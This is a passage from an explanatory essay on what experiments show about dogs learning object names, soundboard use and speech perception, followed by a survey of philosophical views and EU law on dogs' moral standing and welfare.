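Dogs can also learn names quickly during play. In *Rapid learning of object names in dogs* (Fugazza, Andics and colleagues, 2021), owners showed their dogs two new toys and named each one four times while playing with it. Two minutes later, Whisky picked the right toy on 17 of 24 trials and Vicky Nina on 15 of 20. Their memory of the names tended to fade within ten minutes to an hour. Play may have drawn their attention to the toy and its name together, but it was also shorter and more familiar than the exclusion task, so we can't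 tell from the study which difference mattered. Bailey also learned her two object names after several more weeks of play with her owner.

### Gifted word learners

Researchers call dogs like these gifted word learners. They use "word" narrowly to mean a spoken label for an object, as *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* explains. They rely on owners to come forward with such dogs, then test whether each dog can fetch its toys by name when it can't see anyone who knows which toy is correct.

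Most pet dogs show no sign of knowing the names of objects when researchers test them individually, according to *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*. Many owners nevertheless believe their dog would pass. Reactor reports that by February 2026, Fugazza had found only about fifty gifted dogs in the world.

Few dogs seem to know only a handful of names. Fugazza told the AKC that she had wanted to compare dogs that knew many names with dogs that knew three to five, but couldn't find any that knew so few, because a dog that learns a few names quickly can go on to learn hundreds. When Fugazza and colleagues gave 20 ordinary dogs the same playful lessons as Whisky and Vicky Nina, the dogs chose correctly 49.8% of the time, and many brought the same toy whatever the owner asked for. Months of intensive training don't help most dogs either, according to *Investigating responses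 to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*, although dogs in one such study learned commands for actions over the same period. Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from talent and how much from early experience with names.

Gifted dogs can remember object names for a long time with enough practice. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021), six dogs had a week to learn 12 new names, and they typically still remembered them two months later. *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024) tested five dogs after two years, and each remembered three to nine of 12 names.

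### Extending a name to new toys

Children who learn the word "cup" for one cup apply it to other cups, usually going by shape. A border collie named Gable went by size instead, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*. After he learned that an L-shaped object was a "gnark", he applied the name to other objects of about the same size.

In 2025, Fugazza's team tested whether gifted dogs could extend a name by what a toy is for. Scientific American's *Some Dogs Can Learn Categories like Human Toddlers Do* describes the experiment:

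1. The owners of ten dogs taught them to call tug toys "pulls" and fetch toys "throws". The toys in each group differed in size, shape and colour, so the dogs could not go by appearance.
2. After four weeks, the owners introduced new toys. For a week they played tug with some and fetch with others, without naming any of them.
3. The owners then asked for a "pull" or a "throw".

Seven dogs completed all the stages and chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. ELTE's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025) says researchers had previously documented this kind of extension only in a few captive animals with years of language training.

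The richest explanation is that the dogs understood "pull" as the name of a kind of thing. A simpler one is that they had linked both the word and each new toy with the same game, so "pull" made them think of tugging and they brought something they had tugged. Even on this explanation, they responded to "pull" by bringing a toy that nobody had ever called by that word, which is more than Rico did when he fetched a familiar toy. The result meets the second of the weaker standards, though "pull" may be closer to the name of an activity than of an object.

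### Learning from other people's conversations

Toddlers of about 18 months can learn words by overhearing conversations. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 tested whether ten gifted dogs could do the same. In one condition, owners named two new toys while playing with the dog. In the other, they passed two new toys to someone else and talked about them while the dog watched. The dogs heard about each toy for only eight minutes in total, according to Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing*.

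Each owner then asked their dog to fetch the new toys by name from another room, where they lay among nine familiar toys. Seven of the ten dogs did better than chance in both conditions. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Dogs Are ‘Gifted Word Learners’ That Learn Language by Eavesdropping* gives overall success rates of 90% after direct teaching and 80% after overhearing, a difference that was not significant. For the first trials, Vetmeduni gives 80% and 100%, respectively.

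A dog that brought one of the two new toys whenever it heard a new name would be right half the time, so 50% is a fairer comparison than the 9% expected from picking at random among all 11 toys. Ten dogs guessing between the two new toys would all be right on their first try about once in a thousand experiments. Gizmodo's *Some Dogs Can Learn New Words by Snooping in Our Conversations* reports that ordinary dogs did no better than chance once the researchers had allowed for their interest in new things.

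In a second experiment, owners showed the dog a toy, put it in a bucket out of sight and only then named it. Most of the dogs still learned the name. They may have followed the speaker's attention to work out what she was talking about, or linked the name with the last toy they saw. An earlier study, *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans’ Referential Behaviour?*, ruled out the second possibility by hiding three objects in three buckets while a person looked into one of them and named what was inside. None of the four dogs reliably learned names this way.

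Kaminski, who had tested Rico, told the Washington Post that calling this "word learning" in the linguistic sense seemed "a little too strong". Rossano, who studies button-pressing dogs at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to see the study repeated in a more controlled way. Smithsonian magazine reports both comments. It is also unclear which objects the dogs think a name covers. In WBHM's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping*, a researcher named Newman points out that a ball that fits in a dog's mouth may seem to the dog very different from one that doesn't.

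None of these experiments meets Brandom's standard. Exclusion comes closest, because it resembles the inference that a thing with one name can't have another. But Chaser accepted up to three names for the same ball, so she probably wasn't following that rule. A better test would use two closed boxes. The owner could tell the dog that one contains a "ball" and the other a "shoe", and then ask for a "toy". If the dog went to the first box, that would be evidence that it linked the words "ball" and "toy", because it couldn't see what was in the boxes. Brandom would still require the dog to be answerable for its claim that the box held a ball.

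### What ordinary dogs' brains register

In 2024, Marianna Boros and colleagues tested whether 18 ordinary dogs knew words by recording their brain waves through electrodes on their heads, so the dogs didn't have to fetch anything. Each dog heard its owner name a toy it knew, and then saw the owner hold up either that toy or a different one. The dogs' brain waves differed when the toy didn't match the name, somewhat as people's do when a word doesn't fit its context. The difference was greater for words that owners said their dogs knew better, and it did not depend on how many names a dog knew.

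The explanation that credits the dogs with the most understanding is that the name brought a particular toy to mind and the dog noticed that it was shown a different one. The simplest is that the dog had usually heard "ball" just before seeing one, and its brain reacted when something else appeared. Either way, the dogs seem to have expected something specific, which is hard to reconcile with how badly ordinary dogs fetch toys by name. Dogs may know more words than their fetching shows, since a dog that wants to play may grab whichever toy it likes best. Or the recordings may pick up associations between words and objects that are too weak to guide a dog's choice.

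Two findings from autumn 2026 concern how dogs perceive speech, not what they understand by it. *Dogs Can Pick Out Word Patterns in Speech* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boglárka Morvai and colleagues played 20 dogs a stream of invented three-syllable words. The stream had no pauses, so only recurring sounds showed where each word began and ended. The dogs' brain signals followed the rhythm of the words when consonants formed the pattern. When vowels formed it, the signals followed the words no better than in a scrambled stream, even though vowels are louder. Twenty people who heard the same recordings followed both patterns, but the consonant pattern more strongly.

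The invented words had no meanings, so the dogs had nothing to understand. A person who listens to a foreign radio station for long enough may start to recognize recurring words without knowing what any of them mean. Dogs probably need to pick words out of speech in this way before they can learn a name from a conversation, but this doesn't tell them what the name stands for.

The other study used "bouba" and "kiki", made-up words that most people match with a round shape and a spiky one, respectively. In *Pet dogs looked longer at a round shape for 'bouba'*, Charles (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Parma played the words to 70 pet dogs facing a round shape on one screen and a spiky shape on another. In 20-second trials, dogs that heard "bouba" looked at the round shape for an average of about 3.4 seconds and the spiky one for 2.6. With "kiki", they looked at the round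 shape for 2.1 seconds and the spiky one for 3.6. The result was the same for 19 dogs whose owners wore headphones and couldn't hear the word. But the dogs' first glance did not depend on the sound.

Nobody had taught these dogs what the words meant. They seem to have noticed a likeness between a sound and a shape, as three-day-old chicks did in another experiment. Most words have no such likeness to the things they name, so a dog has to learn what "ball" refers to from how people use it.

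### Soundboards

A soundboard lets a dog play recorded words by pressing buttons. Thousands of owners have trained their dogs to use one, and many post videos of what looks like conversation. Before asking what a dog means by pressing a button, it helps to know whether the dog recognises the word when somebody else presses the button.

In 2024, Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and colleagues tested whether dogs understand words. Researchers visited 30 dogs at home, and owners ran the same procedure with 29 others. The dogs heard words for food, play and going outside, sometimes spoken by a person and sometimes played by a button. They responded appropriately to the play and outside words whether the words came from a person or a button, and whether the person was their owner or a stranger. For example, a dog might look for a toy after "play" or go to the door after "outside".

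The dogs therefore didn't depend on their owner's tone of voice or body language, which is the usual worry about trained animals. But they could have done the same with two different bells. The experiment shows that dogs link the recordings with what usually follows, but not whether they treat the recordings as words.

A second study that year, by Bastos, Rossano and two colleagues, examined which buttons dogs press on their own. Over 21 months, 152 dogs made about 195,000 recorded presses. They pressed some pairs of buttons, such as "outside" with "potty", more often than they would have by chance. The dogs also weren't simply copying their owners, who pressed "I love you" far more often than the dogs did.

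This is good evidence that dogs press buttons on purpose, but not that they combine words into phrases. Both "outside" and "potty" get an owner to open the door, so a dog that wants to go out has reason to press both. Owners also often put related buttons next to each other, and a dog that presses one may then press its neighbour. Either behaviour would produce pairs that are far from random and make sense to a person.

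### "Water" plus "outside"

The most striking claim is that some dogs invent expressions. Reactor reports that Rossano's project has grown to ten thousand dogs in fifty countries, and that about 800 of them have combined buttons to convey something they had no button for. When one dog's "beach" button broke, she pressed "water" and "outside" instead. Another pressed "mad", "ouch", "stranger" and "paw", and her owner found a foxtail, a barbed grass seed, stuck between the dog's toes.

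The dog whose "beach" button was broken may have pressed "water" and "outside" only because they were the nearest buttons. A sceptical researcher makes this point in the documentary that Reactor describes, and adds that it is now too late to test that dog. Once the two buttons had got her to the beach, they meant "beach" to her, so she might press them again even if she had first pressed them by accident.

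Another problem is that button presses can seem meaningful by coincidence. Suppose a dog has 20 buttons, which makes 190 possible pairs, and its owner could find a fitting meaning for ten of those pairs on a given day. A random pair would then seem meaningful about 5% of the time. If 800 dogs each pressed one random pair, about 42 owners would see a pair that seemed meaningful. These figures are illustrative, but dogs in the project make over a million presses in three months, and people remember the ones that seem apt. The owner who found the foxtail worked out what "stranger" meant only after she had seen it.

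A decisive test would need dogs that had never made the combination before:

1. Teach several dogs "water", "outside" and "beach" separately, and make sure that nobody ever presses the first two together.
2. Move the buttons far apart and let the dogs learn their new places. A dog can't hear a button until it presses it, so it has to know where each one is.
3. Take away "beach" on days when the dog usually asks for it. On other days, take away a different button, such as "ball".
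4. Keep the owner out of sight, give the same response to every press and count only the dog's first attempt.

A dog that chose buttons by position would press whatever was next to the missing button's place. A frustrated dog might press anything, but it should do so no matter which button was missing. If several dogs pressed "water" and "outside" mainly when "beach" was missing, neither position nor frustration would explain it. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

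Even then, the dogs might have pressed two buttons that each reminded them of the beach, without combining the meanings. To rule that out, a researcher would need a pair of words that together mean something neither means alone. She could put one ball in the bedroom and another at the dog's feet, then press "ball" and "bedroom" for a dog that knows both words but has never heard them together. A dog that understood only "ball" would take the nearer ball, and a dog that understood only "bedroom" would have no reason to come back with a ball.

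## What moral standing would these capacities give a dog?

Many philosophers think that a dog needs only the capacity to feel to have moral standing, because a kick hurts it whether or not it understands words. If a dog has moral standing, people owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Someone who injures a neighbour's dog wrongs the neighbour, who now has a vet's bill and a suffering pet. If the dog has moral standing, that person also wrongs the dog.

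How much consideration people owe a dog is a separate question. Some philosophers think moral standing comes in degrees and call the highest degree full moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. A dog might have moral standing and still count for less than a person. It might also have a claim not to suffer but no claim to go on living.

### Is feeling enough?

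In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk, but whether they can suffer. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, built on this to argue that sentience, in the narrow sense of being able to feel good or bad, is both necessary and sufficient for moral standing:

1. A being has moral standing if, and only if, it has interests, which means that what happens to it can matter to it.
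2. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel anything good or bad. A car needs oil, but it doesn't mind running dry.
3. A being that can suffer has at least one interest, which is not to suffer.
4. So all sentient beings have moral standing, and nothing else does.

Singer calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, 2023, *Boundaries of Consideration*). He also holds that equal interests deserve equal weight, so a dog's pain counts as much as an equally bad pain in a person.

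DeGrazia makes a similar argument in terms of welfare. A being with pleasant or unpleasant experiences has a quality of life, so it has an interest in how its life goes. He assumes without argument that having interests is necessary and sufficient for moral standing. But he leaves open whether only sentient beings have interests, because an insect might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined a more extreme case, "Vulcans" who are as complex as people and fully conscious but feel no pleasure or pain. If killing a Vulcan would wrong the Vulcan, step 2 is false. Dogs would have moral standing either way, since they can feel pain.

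Other philosophers begin with what animals do. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard argues that when people pursue their own good, they treat it as something others have reason to respect, which commits them to respecting the good of other creatures too. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum defines injustice as wrongfully thwarting a creature's significant striving. Both limit their theories to sentient animals, and Godfrey-Smith asks what justifies the limit. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, probably to improve their chances of cross-pollination. Godfrey-Smith considers this a simple case of an organism seeking its own good without feeling anything. If seeking one's own good is the basis of moral standing, plants seem to have it too.

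Nussbaum replies that without felt perception and desire, creatures would be mere automata. Godfrey-Smith thinks this overlooks the primrose, which tracks its surroundings and responds to them without feeling. He still accepts something close to Singer's boundary. He thinks agency doesn't matter at all without sentience, but matters a great deal in complex sentient beings, and not only because of the pleasure it brings. He admits that this isn't fully systematic, which he can accept because he thinks people discover which animals are sentient but decide where moral concern should end. Anyone who believes that moral truths are discovered will want a better reason for the boundary.

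Dogs have moral standing on all these views, but the views differ about how someone can wrong a dog. Suppose an owner prevents her dog from doing almost anything it tries to do, and the dog is content anyway. Singer's argument gives her little reason to change, while on Nussbaum's view she may be treating the dog unjustly.

### Does a dog that understands more count for more?

The American philosopher Tom Regan argued in 1983 that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value and a right not to be treated merely as a means. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its future, and it can act to get what it wants. Regan thought that normal mammals qualify by the age of one. There is good evidence that dogs have emotions, desires and memories. The evidence that they have a sense of the future is much weaker, since a dog that waits for a better treat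 may only have learned that waiting is rewarded.

Regan, who held that dogs and people have equal value, imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. He thought the survivors should throw the dog overboard because death would take less from it than from any of the people, and that this would hold even if they had to sacrifice a million dogs to save one person. Critics find this hard to reconcile with equal value. Regan replied that a dog can have equal value and still lose less by dying.

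Gary Varner, another American philosopher, ranks lives in three tiers. Persons have a biographical sense of self, which DeGrazia describes as seeing one's life as a kind of story, with detailed memories, values, relationships and plans. Near-persons lack such a story but can mentally revisit their past or imagine their future. Merely sentient animals live entirely in the present. Andrews (2014), in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, reports that Varner counts no animals as persons. He counts chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and scrub jays as near-persons, and perhaps also rats, monkeys and parrots.

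Varner didn't think there was good evidence that dogs are near-persons, though he argued that people should think of their pets that way. His book came out in 2012, before the experiments in which dogs repeated their own actions on a surprise command. If those dogs remembered doing the actions, that would help make them near-persons, but if they used a simpler kind of memory, they could still be merely sentient. *Far-Persons* (Comstock, 2017) proposes a tier in between, for animals with a weak sense of their own past and future. Dogs might belong there, but their low success rate after an hour isn't evidence that they do, because it measures how long the memory lasted rather than whether the dogs had any sense of themselves.

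The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that the more sophisticated an animal's mind is, the more its interests count. Suppose, for illustration, that a dog's interests count a third as much as a person's. Someone who could relieve the pain of either a person or a dog, but not both, should then help the person unless the dog's pain was more than three times as bad. Kagan's main argument concerns fairness. If people should give priority to the worst off, and a mouse's claims counted as much as a person's, they would have to devote enormous resources to mice, because a mouse's life contains far less good than a human life. Kagan avoids this conclusion by giving a mouse's claims less weight.

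One objection to Kagan's ranking is that being able to plan a holiday doesn't make a toothache matter more. The ranking also depends on capacities that come in degrees, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory with tiers has to justify how much of a capacity is enough for each tier. Nobody has explained why remembering an action for a minute should put a dog in one tier and remembering it for a day in another.

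Immanuel Kant set the highest standard for moral standing. He held that only rational agents, who can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act, are ends in themselves. No experiment comes close to showing that dogs can do this. Even a dog that stopped pressing a button once it no longer wanted the cheese would be acting for a reason without judging whether the reason was good. In Kant's example, a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own humanity. The example is more convincing as an argument against Kant's view, since shooting the dog seems callous only because it is bad for the dog.

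These theories give different advice about how to treat dogs:

| View | Findings on dogs that would count | Causing pain | Painless killing | Overriding a dog's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Pain and pleasure | As bad as equal pain in a person | Bad because the dog loses future pleasure | Bad if the dog is worse off for it |
| Nussbaum | Feeling, striving, social bonds | Unjust if someone wrongfully causes it | Bad if it cuts short what the dog is striving for | Can be unjust even if the dog is content |
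| Regan | Belief, desire, memory, emotion, sense of the future | Normally violates a right | Normally violates a right, but harms the dog less than it would a person | Wrong to treat the dog merely as a means |
| Varner | Memory of its own past, thoughts of its own future | Bad for any sentient animal | Worse if the dog is a near-person | Bad if the dog's life goes worse |
| Kagan | All of these, and reasoning | Bad, but less so than equal pain in a person | Worse the more sophisticated the dog's mind is | Worse the more the dog is capable of choosing |
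| Kant | Only reflective reasoning, which dogs have not shown | Wrong because it makes people cruel | Wrong if it makes people callous | No wrong to the dog |

Self-awareness probably affects the moral importance of pain less than people suppose. In *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, Browning and Veit (2025) describe it as a common view that animals' suffering is less important if they lack self-awareness. A patient can tell herself that an injection will be over in a second, while a dog at the vet may have no idea that the pain will end. But the dog doesn't spend the previous week dreading the appointment. Understanding changes how much someone suffers from an injury, but that is no reason to think the same amount of suffering matters less in a dog.

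A sense of the future may matter more to the ethics of killing. But a healthy young dog that dies painlessly loses years of walks and company, whether or not it could have imagined them. This loss seems to weaken Bentham's argument that killing animals for food is acceptable because they don't dread death as people do and are "never the worse" for being dead. A person usually loses her plans as well as such pleasures, so her death may be a greater loss, even if the dog's is a serious one.

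Rowlands (2019), in *Are animals persons?*, argues that personhood is much more common among animals than philosophers have assumed, because they have looked for the wrong kind of self-awareness. If he is right, a dog might be a person even though it fails the mirror test. This wouldn't show that a dog can see its life as a story, so those who think that ability affects how bad death is could accept his argument and keep their view.

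### Humans with the same capacities

Anyone who gives dogs a lower standing because they can't reason has to consider humans who can't reason either. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap:

1. Suppose a dog has lower standing than a person because it lacks some capacity, such as reasoning or a sense of its own life.
2. Some humans, including newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities, also lack it.
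3. These humans don't have lower standing.
4. So lacking the capacity can't be enough to lower the dog's standing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes several replies, one of which is to base full moral status on something that more humans have. If it is as basic as feeling or simple agency, dogs have it too. If it is the potential to reason, most babies have it, but someone with a permanent cognitive disability may not. Kagan answers that a person with a lifelong cognitive disability could have been able to reason if things had gone differently, whereas a dog could not. But it is unclear why an ability that person never had should affect what others owe them now.

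Another reply is to grant these humans full status by courtesy or by proxy, for instance because their families care about them. That would leave someone without a family poorly protected. It would also give a beloved pet higher status than a stray with an identical mind.

A third reply is that all humans have full status because they belong to a species whose members can typically reason, or because of how they are related to other people, whatever their individual capacities. But if one dog learned to reason as well as a person, it would seem wrong to deny it full status because other dogs couldn't. And relationships better explain why a mother should feed her own child first than why a stranger's suffering would matter less.

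Some philosophers object to the comparison itself. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that those who make it often know very little about the people they describe. Her objection is a good reason to be careful with step 2, but the claim that full standing requires reasoning still fails, because babies can't reason. The argument built on the comparison mainly shows that anyone who discounts a dog's interests needs a reason they would also accept if it were applied to a human. It doesn't prove that a dog's death is as bad as a person's.

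### What owners owe a dog that trusts them

A dog's owner has to feed it but need not feed every other dog in the city, and the dogs' capacities don't explain the difference. In *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*, Judith Benz-Schwarzburg, Susana Monsó and Ludwig Huber argue that owners have extra duties because of their power over dogs and the way dogs respond to people. Owners decide what a dog eats, where it goes and whether it mates, and the dog has little choice of owner. They follow the philosopher Clare Palmer, who holds that people's duty to wild animals is mainly not to harm them, but that people must also help animals they have made dependent on them. A dog depends on its owner for food, shelter and the chance to learn how to live with people and other dogs.

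Benz-Schwarzburg and her colleagues conclude that owners must give their dogs a good life. They don't think this means giving dogs whatever they want, because many dogs would eat until they were ill, and because breeders have selected dogs for their eagerness to cooperate, which the authors compare to indoctrination. They also think a good life takes more than pleasure. They imagine Frida, a dog that never leaves the house but has good food, a soft bed and plenty of toys. She is happy overall and hardly ever in pain. In their view her life is still not a good one, because she can't explore, meet other dogs or face challenges, and so can't flourish as the kind of animal she is.

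Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could reply that Frida would enjoy life more if she went out. We may pity her because we don't really believe that such a dog would be happy. If she would enjoy no other life more, it is harder to say what she is missing. But for real dogs the dispute matters little in practice, since both sides would agree that the owner should walk the dog.

The paper also argues that owners have a duty not to betray a dog's trust. The dog doesn't need a theory of mind or any idea of what trust requires. It is enough that dogs bond with particular people and rely on them, which makes them vulnerable. Research on attachment supports this modest claim. The duty gives an owner a reason not to lure a frightened dog with a treat and then grab it, even if the dog would soon get over it.

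Owners can also let dogs make more choices. James Yeates proposes that people should defer to an animal's choice when they don't know what it will enjoy, when they are biased, or when having no control would itself be unpleasant for the animal. An owner who can't tell which of two paths her dog would prefer could let it choose. She needs to know that the choice is safe and may matter to the dog, but not whether the dog reasons about the paths.

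### When precaution matters

Jonathan Birch has argued that if the evidence makes an animal's sentience a realistic possibility, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for proof. He would have citizens' panels help decide which precautions are proportionate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that crabs feel pain, and that a cook can stun a crab cheaply before boiling it. On Birch's view, the cook should stun the crab even though no one has proved that it feels pain.

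Precaution makes much less difference for dogs, because the evidence that they feel pain is already strong enough to justify a vet giving an injured dog painkillers. Very young puppies are an exception, because they may not be conscious yet when breeders dock their tails, usually in the first few days of life. If it is unclear whether a puppy feels the cut, precaution is a good reason not to dock its tail for appearance.

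Precaution is less useful when the uncertainty concerns what a dog understands. Benz-Schwarzburg and her colleagues suggest that people should perhaps err on the side of caution and assume that dogs sometimes act from moral motives, such as empathy. But crediting a dog with too much understanding can harm it. An owner who assumes that her dog feels guilty may punish it when it is only trying to appease her. Benz-Schwarzburg and her colleagues quote a warning that misreading appeasement gestures can lead to a bite.

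### Would pigs and goats have the same claims?

If a dog's abilities give it a claim to better treatment, other animals with the same abilities have that claim too. Lea and Osthaus, who found nothing exceptional about dogs' minds, describe similar abilities in several farm animals. Goats can learn a route round an obstacle by watching a person, and both goats and horses communicate intentionally with people in some of the same ways dogs do. Pigs use other pigs' behaviour to find food faster, and show some signs of taking another's perspective. They have also passed a test of whether they remember what happened, where and when, while comparable tests of dogs had shown only that they linked what with where.

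Chimpanzees and dolphins do better than dogs on tests of self-awareness, so anyone who ranks animals' moral standing by that ability should place them above dogs. Dogs seem unusually good at using people's behaviour as a guide, but that skill would be an odd basis for moral standing, since an animal that ignores people can suffer just as much.

Living with a dog gives its owner a good reason to pay for its operation before a strange pig's, but it doesn't justify farmers treating pigs badly. Farmers breed their pigs, confine them and make them wholly dependent, so by Palmer's reasoning they have a duty to help the pigs as well as not to harm them. Someone who would object to a dog spending its life in a narrow crate needs to explain why a pig's confinement is different, and it isn't enough to say that dogs are cleverer.

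### What the law gives dogs

In 2026 the European Union adopted its first law on the welfare of dogs and cats, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). It calls animals "sentient beings that are able to experience emotions and pain". It also treats dogs as goods in a market and places them, like other live animals, under the common agricultural policy. According to Gavinelli's *The new EU rules on the welfare and traceability* (2026), the law will start to apply two years after it enters into force, with some provisions delayed for three, five or ten years.

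In the signed text, the European Parliament and Council (2026) define a dog's welfare to include "an overall positive mental experience of life", which goes well beyond preventing pain. The regulation's preamble calls for dogs over eight weeks old to have at least an hour outdoors each day, and for an end to long periods of tethering. It would allow tail docking and ear cropping only for medical reasons. It also says breeders should not physically restrain dogs during mating, which gives a little weight to what the dogs want.

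These welfare standards apply to breeders, sellers and shelters, while ordinary owners mainly have to microchip and register their dogs. The regulation doesn't cover laboratory dogs, which come under a separate directive, and member states may exempt police and military dogs from the rules on painful handling and tethering. According to the preamble, killing should cause as little pain and distress as possible and must normally be done by a vet with the operator's consent. This protects a dog from a painful death but doesn't recognise any claim to go on living. People can still buy and sell dogs and decide whether the dogs breed.

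A 2025 court case shows how little sentience can change a dog's legal status as property. A dog escaped while workers were taking it to an Iberia plane in Buenos Aires, and nobody found it. The passenger asked for €5,000 for her distress. Iberia offered no more than the limit for lost baggage, which Belga's *European Court of Justice rules that dogs on planes are legally considered* gives as about €1,600. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Air carrier liability* (2025) explains that, apart from cargo, the treaty on air travel covers only passengers and baggage, so a dog counts as baggage because it is not a passenger. Airlines must respect a dog's welfare during the journey, but the baggage limit still applies unless the passenger has declared a higher value and paid any extra charge.

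A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises the court for accepting that "baggage" ordinarily means objects but drawing no conclusion from this, and for confining the EU's duty towards sentient animals to their care during transport. Even if the passenger had won, the money would have compensated her for losing the dog, and nobody would have had to pay for what happened to the dog itself.
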